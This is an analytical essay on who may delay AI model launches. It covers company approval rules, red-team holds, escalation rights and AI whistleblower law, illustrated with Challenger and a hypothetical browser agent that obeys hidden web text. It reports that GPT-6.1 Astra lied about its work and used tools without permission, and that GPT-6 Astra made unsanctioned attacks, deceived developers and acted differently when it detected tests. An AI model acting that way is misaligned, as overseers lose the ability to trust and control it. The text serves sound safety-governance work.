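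The authority to go beyond the thresholds matters because a launch can be harmful without meeting them. The flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025, for example, was far below the level of severe harm in the Preparedness Framework. Under the 2025 terms, the committee could stop a similar launch on its own judgement.

But OpenAI's launches go ahead unless the committee acts, and its members are part-time directors who depend on the company to tell them about problems in time. Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that the committee could ask for a release to be delayed until particular safeguards were in place, but he declined to say whether it had ever done so. If it never has, outsiders cannot tell whether the power deters bad launches or the committee is unwilling to use it.

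### Approval at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft

Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of carrying out the policy, decided together whether a model could go ahead. Before proceeding, they had to share the decision and the evidence with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose Anthropic's directors. The launch did not require approval from either body. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and put more weight on regular published risk reports, so this procedure may have changed.

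Requiring a second person's approval makes a hasty launch harder, provided that person is free to refuse. In 2024 Anthropic appointed Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, as Responsible Scaling Officer. Kaplan had more standing to challenge the chief executive than a red team lead would have, but he also helped run the research whose results the scaling policy was meant to check.

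Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, updated in September 2025, requires a safety case once a model reaches a critical capability level. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The model cannot be generally released until the "appropriate" governance function finds the case adequate. This rightly makes delay the default, but the framework does not name the person who would sign off.

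Under Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework of February 2025, staff who want to deploy a high-risk model must argue that they have reduced the risk to low or medium, that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk, and that the safeguards will make deployment secure. The executives responsible for AI governance, or their delegates, make the final decision.

| Company | Document | Who makes the final decision | What others do |
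|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | April 2025 | Chief executive or a delegate | Advisory group recommends; board may reverse |
| Anthropic | May 2025, since rewritten | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board and trust are informed before launch |
| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | "Appropriate" governance function | Staff prepare a safety case |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | AI governance executives or delegates | Staff submit evidence and a recommendation |

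None of these documents gives a red team the power to delay or veto a launch. They cover dangerous capabilities rather than ordinary product flaws, which normally go through a less public process.

A company also has to enforce its approval rule. Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint safety board that was supposed to approve major releases of OpenAI's models. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without the board's approval. Microsoft at first disputed this but later confirmed it. A launch system that blocks any model without a recorded approval would make unapproved releases harder.

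### Challenger and the burden of proof

In principle, these frameworks require the people who want to launch a model to show that it is safe enough. The night before the space shuttle Challenger's last flight, the burden of proof shifted during a single meeting to the people who opposed the launch.

Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. A joint in one of its solid rocket boosters had failed. These joints were sealed by rubber O-rings, and cold rubber is slower to spring back into a gap. On the evening of 27 January, with freezing weather forecast, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised NASA by teleconference not to launch with the O-rings below 53°F (12°C), the coldest temperature of any previous launch.

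NASA's managers pushed back hard. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project, asked whether Thiokol wanted to wait until April. George Hardy, another manager, was appalled by the advice but said he would not launch against the contractor's recommendation. Thiokol's staff then left the call for about half an hour to confer. A senior manager told Robert Lund, the vice-president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers agreed to recommend launch without polling the engineers.

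Roger Boisjoly, one of those engineers, told the presidential commission on the accident that it had been "up to us to prove" that the launch was unsafe. He called this the reverse of a normal flight review. Lund gave a similar account and said they could not prove absolutely that the motor would not work.

The engineers had seen O-ring damage on a 53°F flight but also on a 75°F flight, and the charts they presented left out the flights without damage. The commission later compared all 24 flights for which it had booster data. All four flights at 63°F or below had O-ring damage, compared with three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance of all four coldest flights being among the seven with damage would be about 1 in 300. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because the cut-off was chosen after looking at the results.

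Even without that calculation, it was clear that the proposed launch was outside NASA's experience. With so little data, the decision depended on who had the burden of proof. The launch should go ahead if Thiokol had to prove danger, but wait for a warmer day if NASA had to show that the boosters were safe.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan argued in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that NASA staff largely followed the agency's rules, in a culture that had come to accept O-ring damage and expected objections to be backed by numbers. If Vaughan is right, choosing more careful managers would not have been enough, and NASA needed a rule for what to do when the evidence was unclear.

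At the browser-agent company, the product owner might ask the red team to show that hidden text will cause real losses. With two weeks left, the team probably can't. The product owner should instead have to provide evidence that the losses will be acceptably small.

### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, in October 2026. On 28 September, the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had cancelled the release, and OpenAI confirmed it the same day. Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety.

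Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than earlier models and gave false accounts of what it had and had not done during a task. She said it also went beyond its assignments and used outside tools and services without asking permission (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). Each fault makes the other worse, because a user can correct an agent that oversteps and admits it, but may never notice one that oversteps and reports that everything went to plan.

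OpenAI gave few details. Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems at City St George's, University of London, pointed out that the public could not tell how likely the model was to cause harm. Fazl Barez, who leads an AI governance initiative at Oxford, noted that OpenAI had not explained what it meant by staying within scope and authorisation. Both comments appear in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*. The browser-agent team's result of 12 failures in 200 attempts is more informative than anything in these accounts.

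The accounts also leave out who made the decision. Jain explained it but may not have made it. Under Appendix B, chief executive Sam Altman or a delegate would decide, with advice from the Safety Advisory Group. It is unclear whether Appendix B applied, because deception and overstepping are not among the three capabilities that the Preparedness Framework tracks: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. These behaviors could still matter indirectly, since a model with dangerous hacking abilities needs safeguards against acting on its own, and one possible safeguard is evidence that it reliably follows instructions. The advisory group may have found that evidence too weak. It is just as possible that Jain persuaded Altman directly, or that the board's committee stepped in.

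Whoever made the decision, OpenAI deserves credit for accepting a real setback when it scrapped Astra 6.1. Jackson (2026) observed in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that the news came the day before DevDay, OpenAI's developer conference, and that some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models. The cancellation is strong evidence that safety tests can stop a launch at OpenAI, but it does little to show that anyone there could have stopped this one against Altman's wishes.

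It is also hard to tell what standard a model must meet for OpenAI to release it. On the day of the cancellation, the UK's AI Security Institute reported on GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale. In simulations, GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models and created fake identities to deceive software developers. It often appeared to detect that it was in a simulation, but it also attacked targets it had described as real. OpenAI had released one model with broadly similar faults and cancelled the next. The two models may differ greatly, but OpenAI published no figures with the cancellation that would show this.

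GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November, seven weeks after the cancellation. Jackson had reported that OpenAI intended to build future versions of GPT-6 on the same base model as GPT-6.1 Astra while working on the faults. The safety report for the new model, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), has a section headed "Blocker Deception". Press coverage of the launch focused more on professional work and price. Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, reported that the new model beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points on a test of professional tasks, at less than a third of the cost.

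Good new scores for GPT-6.2 Astra would not be enough to show that OpenAI had fixed the problem, because OpenAI could have changed the tests or lowered the pass mark. The best evidence would be both models' rates of deception and overstepping on the same tests, alongside a pass mark that OpenAI had set in advance. Barez adds that the improvement must also hold on tests the developers did not train for, because training a model to do better on the tests that exposed a fault may leave the cause in place.

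### Whether a company should decide alone

Jackson thought that OpenAI was right to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra but that the decision should not have been OpenAI's. A company earns money by having the best model on the market, and a rival may release a similar model while a careful company waits. OpenAI's record added to the worry, because its agents had attacked outside organisations and the company had apparently taken weeks to tell Australian officials that the agents had accessed government medical data. Jackson wanted governments to assess models and decide whether they were safe enough to release.

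Baronchelli compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail, which nobody would expect a carmaker to sell. The comparison is good, but it leaves open who should decide whether to launch. In the European Union, a carmaker needs official approval before selling a new type of car. In the United States, carmakers certify their own cars, and the regulator can order a recall later. Both systems are stricter than trusting a company's judgement, because the law sets safety standards.

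Government approval also has problems. Officials would see less of the model than its developers do, and could rely heavily on the developers' tests. In this case those tests, not an outside examiner, led to the cancellation. Barez supports independent oversight but warns that companies might shape the rules in their own favour. A company might also treat an official licence as proof that it had done enough.

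The case for an outside veto is strongest where a mistake could kill many people who never agreed to the risk. Companies would still need internal powers to delay or stop a launch, because a regulator is unlikely to review every browser agent and may not see a finished model until the company has been using it internally for weeks.

### For and against a red team veto

A company could give its red team a veto over launches. The researcher who watched the agent obey hidden text understands the failure better than an executive who reads one line about it. The researcher also has less to gain from an on-time launch, at least if the company has protected the team's pay and appointments. A veto would also force the product owner to take findings seriously early, while the design is still easy to change.

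However, deciding whether to launch requires more than expertise in attack. The red team may know little about how many people the product would help, or whether a limited release would contain the risk. Delay can also be dangerous, because if the new version of the agent fixes a worse flaw in the version already on sale, a veto leaves users with that flaw.

Letting a red team lead block any launch would also create an accountability problem. Directors and executives answer to owners, regulators and courts for what the company does, while the lead usually answers to a manager. The lead would have the most power over a launch but little responsibility for the company's other duties. The product owner might start to treat safety as someone else's job and take the lack of a veto as approval.

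When serious flaws are rare, most of even a good red team's objections will often be mistaken. In a hypothetical set of 100 launches, five have a flaw serious enough to justify stopping. The team catches four of the five and wrongly objects to one in ten of the other 95, so roughly ten of its 14 or so objections are mistaken. If each objection is a veto, about ten good products are blocked until the team changes its mind. If each is a two-week hold, the mistaken objections cause about 20 weeks of delay in total, and the company still has a chance to stop the four bad launches.

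A veto also puts great pressure on the person who holds it. Thiokol had something close to a veto over the Challenger launch, because Hardy had said he would not launch against its recommendation. But NASA was a vital customer, the managers on the call were plainly unhappy, and Thiokol gave way within the hour. A red team lead who can single-handedly cancel a product will face the same kind of pressure from colleagues, and may avoid it by rating the finding as less serious. Protection against retaliation would help, but making the decision alone would still be hard.

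A red team's veto is easier to defend when the company has agreed on a clear limit in advance. For example, if the company bars the launch of any agent that sends users' passwords to strangers in testing, the team only has to show that the agent does this. Most findings are less clear and require somebody to weigh a risk against a benefit.

### A hold that only a named executive can lift

For most findings, a time-limited hold is a better power for a red team than a veto. The team can stop the launch on its own authority, but one named executive can lift the hold by giving reasons in writing. This guarantees that the team's evidence affects the launch and leaves the final decision with someone who is accountable for the whole company.

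The executive should have ten working days to decide whether to lift the stop. If they don't decide by then, the question should go to the chief executive and then to the board's safety committee, and the product should stay on hold until someone decides. If the stop instead expired automatically after ten days, an executive could avoid responsibility for the launch by waiting.

The executive who can lift a hold should be someone whose pay does not depend on the launch. OpenAI's framework lets the chief executive designate anyone to make the final decision. If a company designated its head of product, the decision would fall to the person with the most to gain from lifting the hold. The company should also name a deputy to cover holidays.

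The written reasons should identify the finding, the remaining risk, the safeguards in place and the date by which the company will review the decision. They can be short, so the executive could write them in ten minutes in an emergency, such as a release that fixes a flaw criminals are already exploiting.

Red teams can also misuse holds. A team that renewed the same hold every fortnight could delay a launch indefinitely, which OpenAI's rule prevents. The company could allow one hold per finding and require new evidence for a second hold on the same finding. But it should not require a complete finding before the first hold. The expert testers who were uneasy about the GPT-4o update of April 2025 had no failure rate to offer. A hold of a few days would have given OpenAI time to ask what was bothering them and build a rough test for it, though the test might not have caught the problem.

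The most serious weakness is that the executive may lift every hold. A company can discourage this by counting the holds, recording who lifted each one, and checking later whether the predicted harm occurred. If an executive has lifted 20 of 20 holds, either the red team is objecting to trivial problems or the executive is not reviewing its objections seriously, and any later incidents should help show which.

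At the browser-agent company, the red team lead could place a hold as soon as the 12 failures proved repeatable. The engineers might then make the agent ask its user before it sends a message or buys anything, and the red team would rerun its 200 attempts. If the executive wanted to launch without that change, they would have to explain in writing why 12 failures in 200 attempts were acceptable.

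## How researchers can escalate a finding without being punished

At the browser-agent company, the red team lead decides whether to place a hold, and may consider the 12 failures in 200 attempts less serious than the researcher does. The researcher then needs an escalation right, a guaranteed way to take a finding above the person who rejected it. For the right to work, the next person up must answer by a fixed date, and nobody may punish the researcher for escalating.

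### How an escalation right differs from other routes

An escalation right obliges a manager to reply to the researcher. The open-door policy that many managers have only allows staff to come and talk to them, so a manager can listen, promise to think about it and then do nothing without breaking the policy.

A complaint accuses somebody of wrongdoing, so the company has to establish who did what and treat the accused fairly. A researcher can escalate a finding without accusing anyone, because the product owner may have weighed the hidden-text attack honestly and still got it wrong. If a complaints line is the only formal route, researchers have to turn a disagreement about evidence into a charge against a colleague, and many will let the matter drop instead.

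When a researcher blows the whistle to a regulator, any protection comes from the law and depends on what they report, to whom, and on what grounds. Public disclosure, for example to a newspaper, usually has the weakest legal protection, and it can help attackers exploit a flaw that nobody has fixed. Neither route is likely to change a launch that is two weeks away.

### A ladder with deadlines

The browser-agent company has ten working days until launch, so its escalation ladder has to be quick. This one would take eight:

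| Step | Who receives the finding | Time for a written answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Red team lead | 2 working days |
| 2 | An executive outside the product line | 3 working days |
| 3 | Chief executive | 3 working days |
| At any point | A named director | 1 working day to acknowledge |

Each answer should state whether the recipient accepts the facts, what they will do, and why; simply acknowledging the finding is not enough. If a deadline passes without an answer, the finding should automatically go to the next level, as an unanswered hold does, so that the researcher doesn't have to decide at each step whether to annoy someone more senior.

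A researcher who still disagrees should be able to attach a dissent to the launch papers. The officials who made the final decision to launch Challenger did not know that Thiokol's engineers had objected, because the managers on the previous evening's call had not told them. NASA's project rules now let staff ask for a formal dissent, in which both sides write down the facts they agree on, their positions and their reasons, and the next level of management decides. Listing the agreed facts is a good idea for AI companies too, since the product owner and the researcher may both accept the figure of 12 in 200 and disagree only about whether real attackers would bother.

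The named director is there for cases when the usual escalation steps fail, for instance because the chief executive is pressing for the launch. Researchers should be able to go to the director without asking permission or finishing the earlier steps. The director can ask the chief executive for the written answer without understanding prompt injection in depth.

Punishment for escalating a finding is hard to prevent because it is seldom obvious. A manager can give the researcher a middling review or a duller project, and can often find a respectable reason for either. The company could require somebody outside the researcher's reporting line to approve any dismissal, demotion, transfer or poor rating in the year after an escalation. A determined manager could still punish the researcher, but would have to explain the timing.

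### Anthropic's channel for reporting noncompliance

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* includes a process for reporting possible breaches of the policy. Staff may report anonymously or under their own names, and they can choose among recipients who include the Responsible Scaling Officer and at least one executive who does not report to that officer.

Anthropic promises to protect people from retaliation for reporting. It also promises to investigate each report promptly, correct the problems it can substantiate, and document the report and its own findings. The board receives a quarterly update on all reports, substantiated or not. If a substantiated report involves a material safety risk, Anthropic must notify the board promptly and may also tell the public.

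Who receives a report matters because the Responsible Scaling Officer's duties can conflict. The officer approves decisions to develop or deploy models, interprets the policy, and handles reports of violations. A researcher who thinks a launch broke the policy could therefore be reporting to the person who approved the launch and who will interpret the rule. When a report concerns the officer's own conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member.

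Anthropic's reporting channel has no fixed deadline for an answer, and it covers only breaches of the company's scaling policy. A finding that hidden text can make a browser agent buy the wrong thing would probably fall outside it, because the policy deals with catastrophic risks. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, which supports AI insiders, examined a more detailed Anthropic document on the channel. It noted that Anthropic explicitly did not present the document as a complete whistleblowing policy, and that other policies, not public at the time, handled other misconduct.

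Anthropic's process for its Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months, comes closer to recording dissent. The company asks staff to look for weak methods and missing evidence in the draft, and their comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer with the report. After those two approve it, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust also receive the comments. A researcher can therefore get a criticism to directors without anyone alleging a breach. But directors normally receive it after the decision, on a schedule largely unrelated to any particular launch.

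About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside review of whether it kept its main procedural commitments. The reviewers could usefully check how long the company took to answer reports and what happened to the careers of the people who filed them.

### OpenAI's non-disparagement terms

Until 2024 OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements that barred them from criticising the company for life. Those who refused risked losing vested equity (shares or similar rights they had already earned). Daniel Kokotajlo, the researcher who later described Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India, refused to sign. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the equity he risked at nearly $2 million.

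After press coverage in May 2024, OpenAI released former employees from the terms. Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to equity. Anthropic had also used non-disparagement terms in some severance agreements. It now promises not to impose such terms where they could discourage people from raising safety concerns in public, and to let people disclose the existence of any such clause it does offer. The second promise is valuable because outsiders who don't know about an agreement may assume that a former employee is silent because they are satisfied.

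In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked for an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. The signatories accepted that people should use such a process before going public, but wanted to keep the freedom to go public until one existed.

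Non-disparagement terms remain in use elsewhere in the industry. In August 2026, a former Facebook executive was still fighting an arbitration decision that blocked her from promoting her memoir or disparaging Meta, according to Law360's *Facebook Whistleblower Fights For Right To Promote Memoir*. Meta argued that she had agreed to arbitrate such disputes when she accepted a $780,000 payout.

### OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy

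OpenAI published a Raising Concerns Policy in October 2024. The January 2026 version separates misconduct from "AI Safety Concerns", which include unsafe model behaviour, weak safeguards and gaps in red teaming or launch processes. The 12 failures would clearly count as safety concerns.

OpenAI aims to acknowledge a report of misconduct within two business days and, barring unusual circumstances, to send an update within 30 days. An investigator gathers documents and interviews people. In cases such as alleged retaliation, the company may check on the reporter 30 to 45 days after the investigation closes.

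None of those deadlines apply to a safety concern. OpenAI encourages staff to raise it first in ordinary discussions about research or launches. If that fails, they can go to the Compliance team, or to an Integrity Line that accepts anonymous reports and lets the company reply without learning who sent them. Compliance reviews the concern with relevant experts. It may then pass the concern to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee, or conclude that the right people are already dealing with it. OpenAI states that the process is not a formal investigation. Compliance tells an anonymous reporter when the review is over.

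Treating the two differently makes some sense, because compliance staff can work out whether somebody took a bribe but are poorly placed to overrule engineers on whether a 6% failure rate is acceptable. Instead, they check whether the right decision makers had enough information. At the invented company, that check could help a lot, because the safety committee may have seen only the word "occasionally". It does little for a researcher if the right people saw the evidence and weren't persuaded. Without a deadline, the review can also finish after the launch.

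A researcher can get the faster process by alleging an intentional breach of OpenAI's safety policies, which counts as misconduct. This gives researchers who would rather discuss the evidence a reason to accuse a colleague instead. OpenAI could remove that incentive by giving safety concerns a deadline tied to the launch date.

OpenAI prohibits retaliation, including subtle forms such as isolating somebody or reducing their responsibilities. However, its definition of retaliation excludes "honest feedback or performance management", and an employer in a disputed case would cite poor performance. Sayidali and colleagues describe how hard such disputes are to resolve. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male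 employee, which she denies.

Company promises may also be hard to enforce. AIWI points out that internal policies generally create legal rights only if they do so explicitly, and that standard US employment terms give managers wide discretion to dismiss people. It cites research in which more than nine in ten retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws involved people who had reported internally. Reporting internally therefore doesn't guarantee safety, though the figure doesn't prove that it is more dangerous than going to a regulator, since most people probably try their own company first.

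### When the recipient is the person complained about

Anthropic's rule about the Responsible Scaling Officer addresses the most obvious conflict of interest but leaves others. A complaint about the chief executive may still go to someone who reports to the chief executive, as long as that person doesn't report to the Responsible Scaling Officer. OpenAI checks for conflicts of interest before it assigns a misconduct report, but it describes no such check for safety concerns, which all go through Compliance. The Compliance staff may depend for their budget on the executives a concern is about.

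Nobody whose decision or conduct is in question should choose the investigator, see the reporter's name or edit the result. Complaints about the chief executive should go straight to a director. These rules would cover most cases. Software can apply part of them by asking the reporter whom the concern involves and removing those people from the recipients. Complaints about a director need to go to an outside law firm or a regulator.

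### What California law protects

California's SB 53 has protected some AI whistleblowers since 1 January 2026. It applies to frontier developers, companies that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. It does not cover a start-up that builds a browser agent on another company's model.

According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the law protects all employees who report violations of it, but only "covered employees" who report a catastrophic danger that breaks no law. Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as someone being killed or injured because a developer lost control of a model. A researcher who tests whether a model will help with biological weapons should qualify, but someone who tests browser agents might not. LawAI finds the boundary unclear. The protections don't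 cover outside contractors, who don't count as employees, and may not cover a developer's staff in other states, whose contracts may not be under California law.

The definitions reproduced by FindLaw set a high bar for danger. A catastrophic risk must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. It must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

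An ordinary finding, like the one about the browser agent, can fall far short of that threshold. Suppose attackers put hidden text on a page that 10 million users' agents visit, and 6% of the agents obey it. Those 600,000 hijacked agents would have to cost their users an average of more than about $1,670 each for total losses to pass $1 billion. A researcher would struggle to show reasonable cause to believe that losses would be that high.

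A covered employee may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate or fix the problem. The list does not include journalists. Large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also run an anonymous internal channel. According to the section of the law reproduced on FindLaw, the company must give the person who made the report monthly updates on its investigation and response. It must also share the disclosures and responses with its officers and directors at least quarterly, except any officer or director whom the employee has accused.

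The remedies are fairly strong. An employee first has to show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The employer then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted anyway for legitimate reasons. Courts can order temporary relief while a case continues, and an appeal does not suspend the order. In deciding whether to grant it, they consider whether the punishment would frighten other staff. Employees who win can recover reasonable legal fees.

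The tier that covers violations may be more useful to a red team than it looks, because large developers must follow their published safety frameworks. A researcher who learns that the company skipped a promised test can report the omission without proving that lives are in immediate danger.

### What EU law protects

Since 2 August 2026 the EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive has explicitly applied to breaches of the AI Act. The directive, which works through national laws, requires companies with at least 50 workers to run an internal reporting channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. If a whistleblower suffers harm after reporting, the employer has to prove that it acted for reasons other than the report. Whistleblowers can also go directly to an authority, and the European Commission's AI Office has run an anonymous reporting tool since November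 2025.

The EU directive protects more people than California law does. OpenAI's policy has an EU appendix that extends protection, where the directive requires it, to contractors, suppliers, job applicants, former employees and others, which could help outside red teamers. The directive also protects public disclosure in limited circumstances, such as when nobody acted on an earlier report in time or when the reporter reasonably believes the public is in imminent danger.

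The researcher needs reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true and concerns a breach, or a likely breach, of EU rules the directive covers. Those rules also include product safety, consumer protection, data protection and network security. If hidden text makes the agent send private messages to strangers, data-protection law might apply even where the AI Act does not. The directive does not cover harmful behaviour that breaks none of these rules. It is also uncertain how much the directive would help a researcher employed in San Francisco.

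### The US AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The United States has no federal whistleblower law written for AI. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, and by June 2026 it had not moved beyond its first committee, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. Its supporters included 22 groups, whose letter the Senate Judiciary Committee publicised in *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*.

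In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues thought this gave the proposal its best chance of a vote. A broader draft, the Great American AI Act, contains its own protections. None of these appears to have become law by early December, and any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse.

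The act would protect people who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if the danger breaks no law. That is a much lower threshold than 50 casualties. A worker who faced retaliation could get their job back and double their lost pay. The version in the defence bill would also cover contractors, who do a good deal of red teaming.

The US Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* covers an "AI security vulnerability", but defines the term more narrowly than a red teamer might expect. It means a lapse that could let somebody steal or otherwise acquire advanced AI technology, which leaves out hidden text that hijacks a browser agent. A researcher who reported that flaw would have to argue instead that the agent posed a substantial and specific danger.

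| Finding | SB 53 | EU directive | US bill, if passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model gives expert help with a mass-casualty weapon | Protects covered employees | Protects if a breach is likely | Probably protects |
| Company skipped a catastrophic-risk test it promised in its framework | Protects employees of large developers | Protects if the omission breaches EU rules | Protects only if it creates a specific danger or breaks federal law |
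| Browser agent obeys hidden text in 12 of 200 attempts | Almost certainly outside | Possible under data or consumer law | Uncertain |
| Chatbot flatters users and feeds their doubts | Almost certainly outside | Uncertain | Possible if it endangers public health |

Most findings that a product red team writes up resemble those in the last two rows. For such findings, the company's own escalation process may be the researcher's only protection.

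### Peiter Zatko and Twitter

Two security executives have tested older US protections. Their reports resembled red team findings, though neither worked on AI. Twitter hired Peiter Zatko, a well-known hacker, as head of security in 2020, after teenagers had helped take over famous users' accounts. It dismissed him in January 2022, and that July he filed complaints with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department.

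Zatko alleged that about half of Twitter's staff had access to sensitive live systems, that the company had misled the FTC about its security, and that executives had falsely reassured directors about it. He said that shortly before Twitter dismissed him, he had challenged the information given to a board committee. Twitter said it dismissed him for ineffective leadership and poor performance, and that his account was full of inaccuracies.

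No court decided who was right about the dismissal. The Wall Street Journal reported that Twitter had agreed in June 2022 to pay Zatko about $7 million in a settlement over lost pay. The settlement restricted what he could say publicly but left him free to complain to government agencies and testify to Congress, which he did that September. No regulator appears to have published a ruling on his main allegations. Whistleblowing did not end Zatko's career, and he went on to senior technical jobs in the US government, but few red team researchers have his reputation or could afford his lawyers.

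### Attaullah Baig and WhatsApp

Attaullah Baig, who says he was head of security at WhatsApp, sued its owner, Meta, in September 2025. He alleged that about 1,500 engineers had unrestricted access to user data and that Meta punished him for raising this and other weaknesses. He also alleged that Meta fired him less than two months after he told Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, that he had gone to the SEC (Bloomberg Government, *Ousted WhatsApp Security Exec Sues Meta After Whistleblowing*, 2025). Meta cited poor performance and pointed out that the Labor Department had dismissed his earlier complaint.

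Baig sued under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 law that protects staff of listed companies who report certain kinds of fraud or breaches of SEC rules. On 23 March 2026 Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler dismissed the suit but allowed him to try again. She found that he had not alleged enough facts to show that he reported securities fraud, wire fraud or violations of the SEC's rules on cybersecurity disclosures, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Defeats Ex-Cybersecurity Leader's Retaliation Lawsuit* (2026). Law360's *Baig v. Meta Platforms, Inc. et al* summarises the ruling as also finding that his reports did not relate to internal accounting controls.

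Beeler ruled on whether reports like Baig's, as he described them, fell within the statute, not on whether WhatsApp was insecure or why Meta fired him. By late October Meta was asking the court to permanently dismiss the fourth version of his complaint, according to Law360's *Meta Wants Ex-WhatsApp Security Head's Suit Axed For Good*. Meta argued that Baig still had not shown that the managers responsible for the alleged retaliation knew about his protected reports. The court does not appear to have ruled on that request by early December.

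An anonymous report makes it harder for a manager to retaliate, but if the manager guesses who wrote it, the researcher may struggle to prove that the manager knew. A researcher who expects retaliation may be safer sending a dated report under their own name that lists its recipients. Ideally they should see a lawyer before sending it, because the report should also state which legal duty the flaw may breach. A report that says only "Too many engineers can read user data" describes a security problem, and a court may want to know why the problem also fell under securities law.

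Baig had difficulty partly because Sarbanes-Oxley deals with investors, while his reports concerned possible violations of an FTC order (Daily Journal, *Former WhatsApp cybersecurity chief's whistleblower suit dismissed*, 2026). In October 2026 three members of Congress introduced a bill to protect people who report wrongdoing at companies under the FTC's jurisdiction (Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky, *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers*, 2026). For researchers who report product flaws such as hidden-text attacks, that bill could be more useful than the ones written for AI.

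### Leaks and floods of reports

Companies have a legitimate reason to limit who sees a report on a dangerous model, since it may explain how to misuse the model or reveal how the company trained it. In July 2026, Anthropic stopped promising fully unredacted Risk Reports to all staff with regular clearance, and it now promises them to at least 200 employees. It said some information was too sensitive to share more widely as the company grew.

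Secrecy is a good reason to limit who receives the technical details, but a weak reason to deny researchers a way to escalate. The escalation ladder at the browser-agent company adds only three or four recipients, all of whom the company already trusts with its secrets. The report can give the failure rate and the likely harm while the working attack stays in a restricted file. For highly sensitive projects, the company should clear at least one director in advance so that nobody can use secrecy to block an appeal. A working ladder also gives researchers less reason to go to the press, as the 2024 letter acknowledged.

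Escalation need not overwhelm executives, though they may also fear that every tester with a grievance will write to them. If 20 researchers each escalate three findings a year, and two-thirds are settled at each step of the ladder, the red team lead gets 60 findings, the executive gets 20, and the chief executive gets about seven. A chief executive can read seven short reports a year, or one every seven weeks. Two or three a year remain in dispute after the chief executive's review.

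The real numbers could be higher, especially just before a big launch. The company can merge duplicate reports and apply the rule that a repeated hold requires new evidence. It should not punish researchers for escalations that turn out to be wrong, because they would then wait until they were certain, and the product might be on sale by then.

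## How a risk register records a finding

A risk register is an organisation's maintained list of known risks, with an owner, a rating, a treatment and a status for each. At the browser-agent company, the 12 failures in 200 attempts should become one entry. It should stay in the register until the risk is gone, even if the researcher who found it has moved to another product.

A risk register lists things that might happen, who is responsible for each, and what the company has decided to do about it. Companies keep other records that are easy to confuse with a register. A bug tracker lists defects for engineers to fix, and its tickets close when the engineers finish the work, which may be before anyone has checked that the danger is gone. An incident log covers harm and near misses that have already happened, so it would not include an attack that only the red team has carried out. A safety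 framework sets general rules and does not list individual findings.

The hidden-text attack might need three tickets in the bug tracker: one each for a better filter, a confirmation step and a change to the model's training. The attack is still a single risk, and closing one of the tickets does not close the risk.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes detailed guidance on registers for cybersecurity risks. The current version, *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management (ERM)* (Quinn, Chua and colleagues, 2025), calls for the register to become the ordinary way of communicating about risk. It also warns organisations not to wait for a finished register before fixing obvious problems.

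### What each field is for

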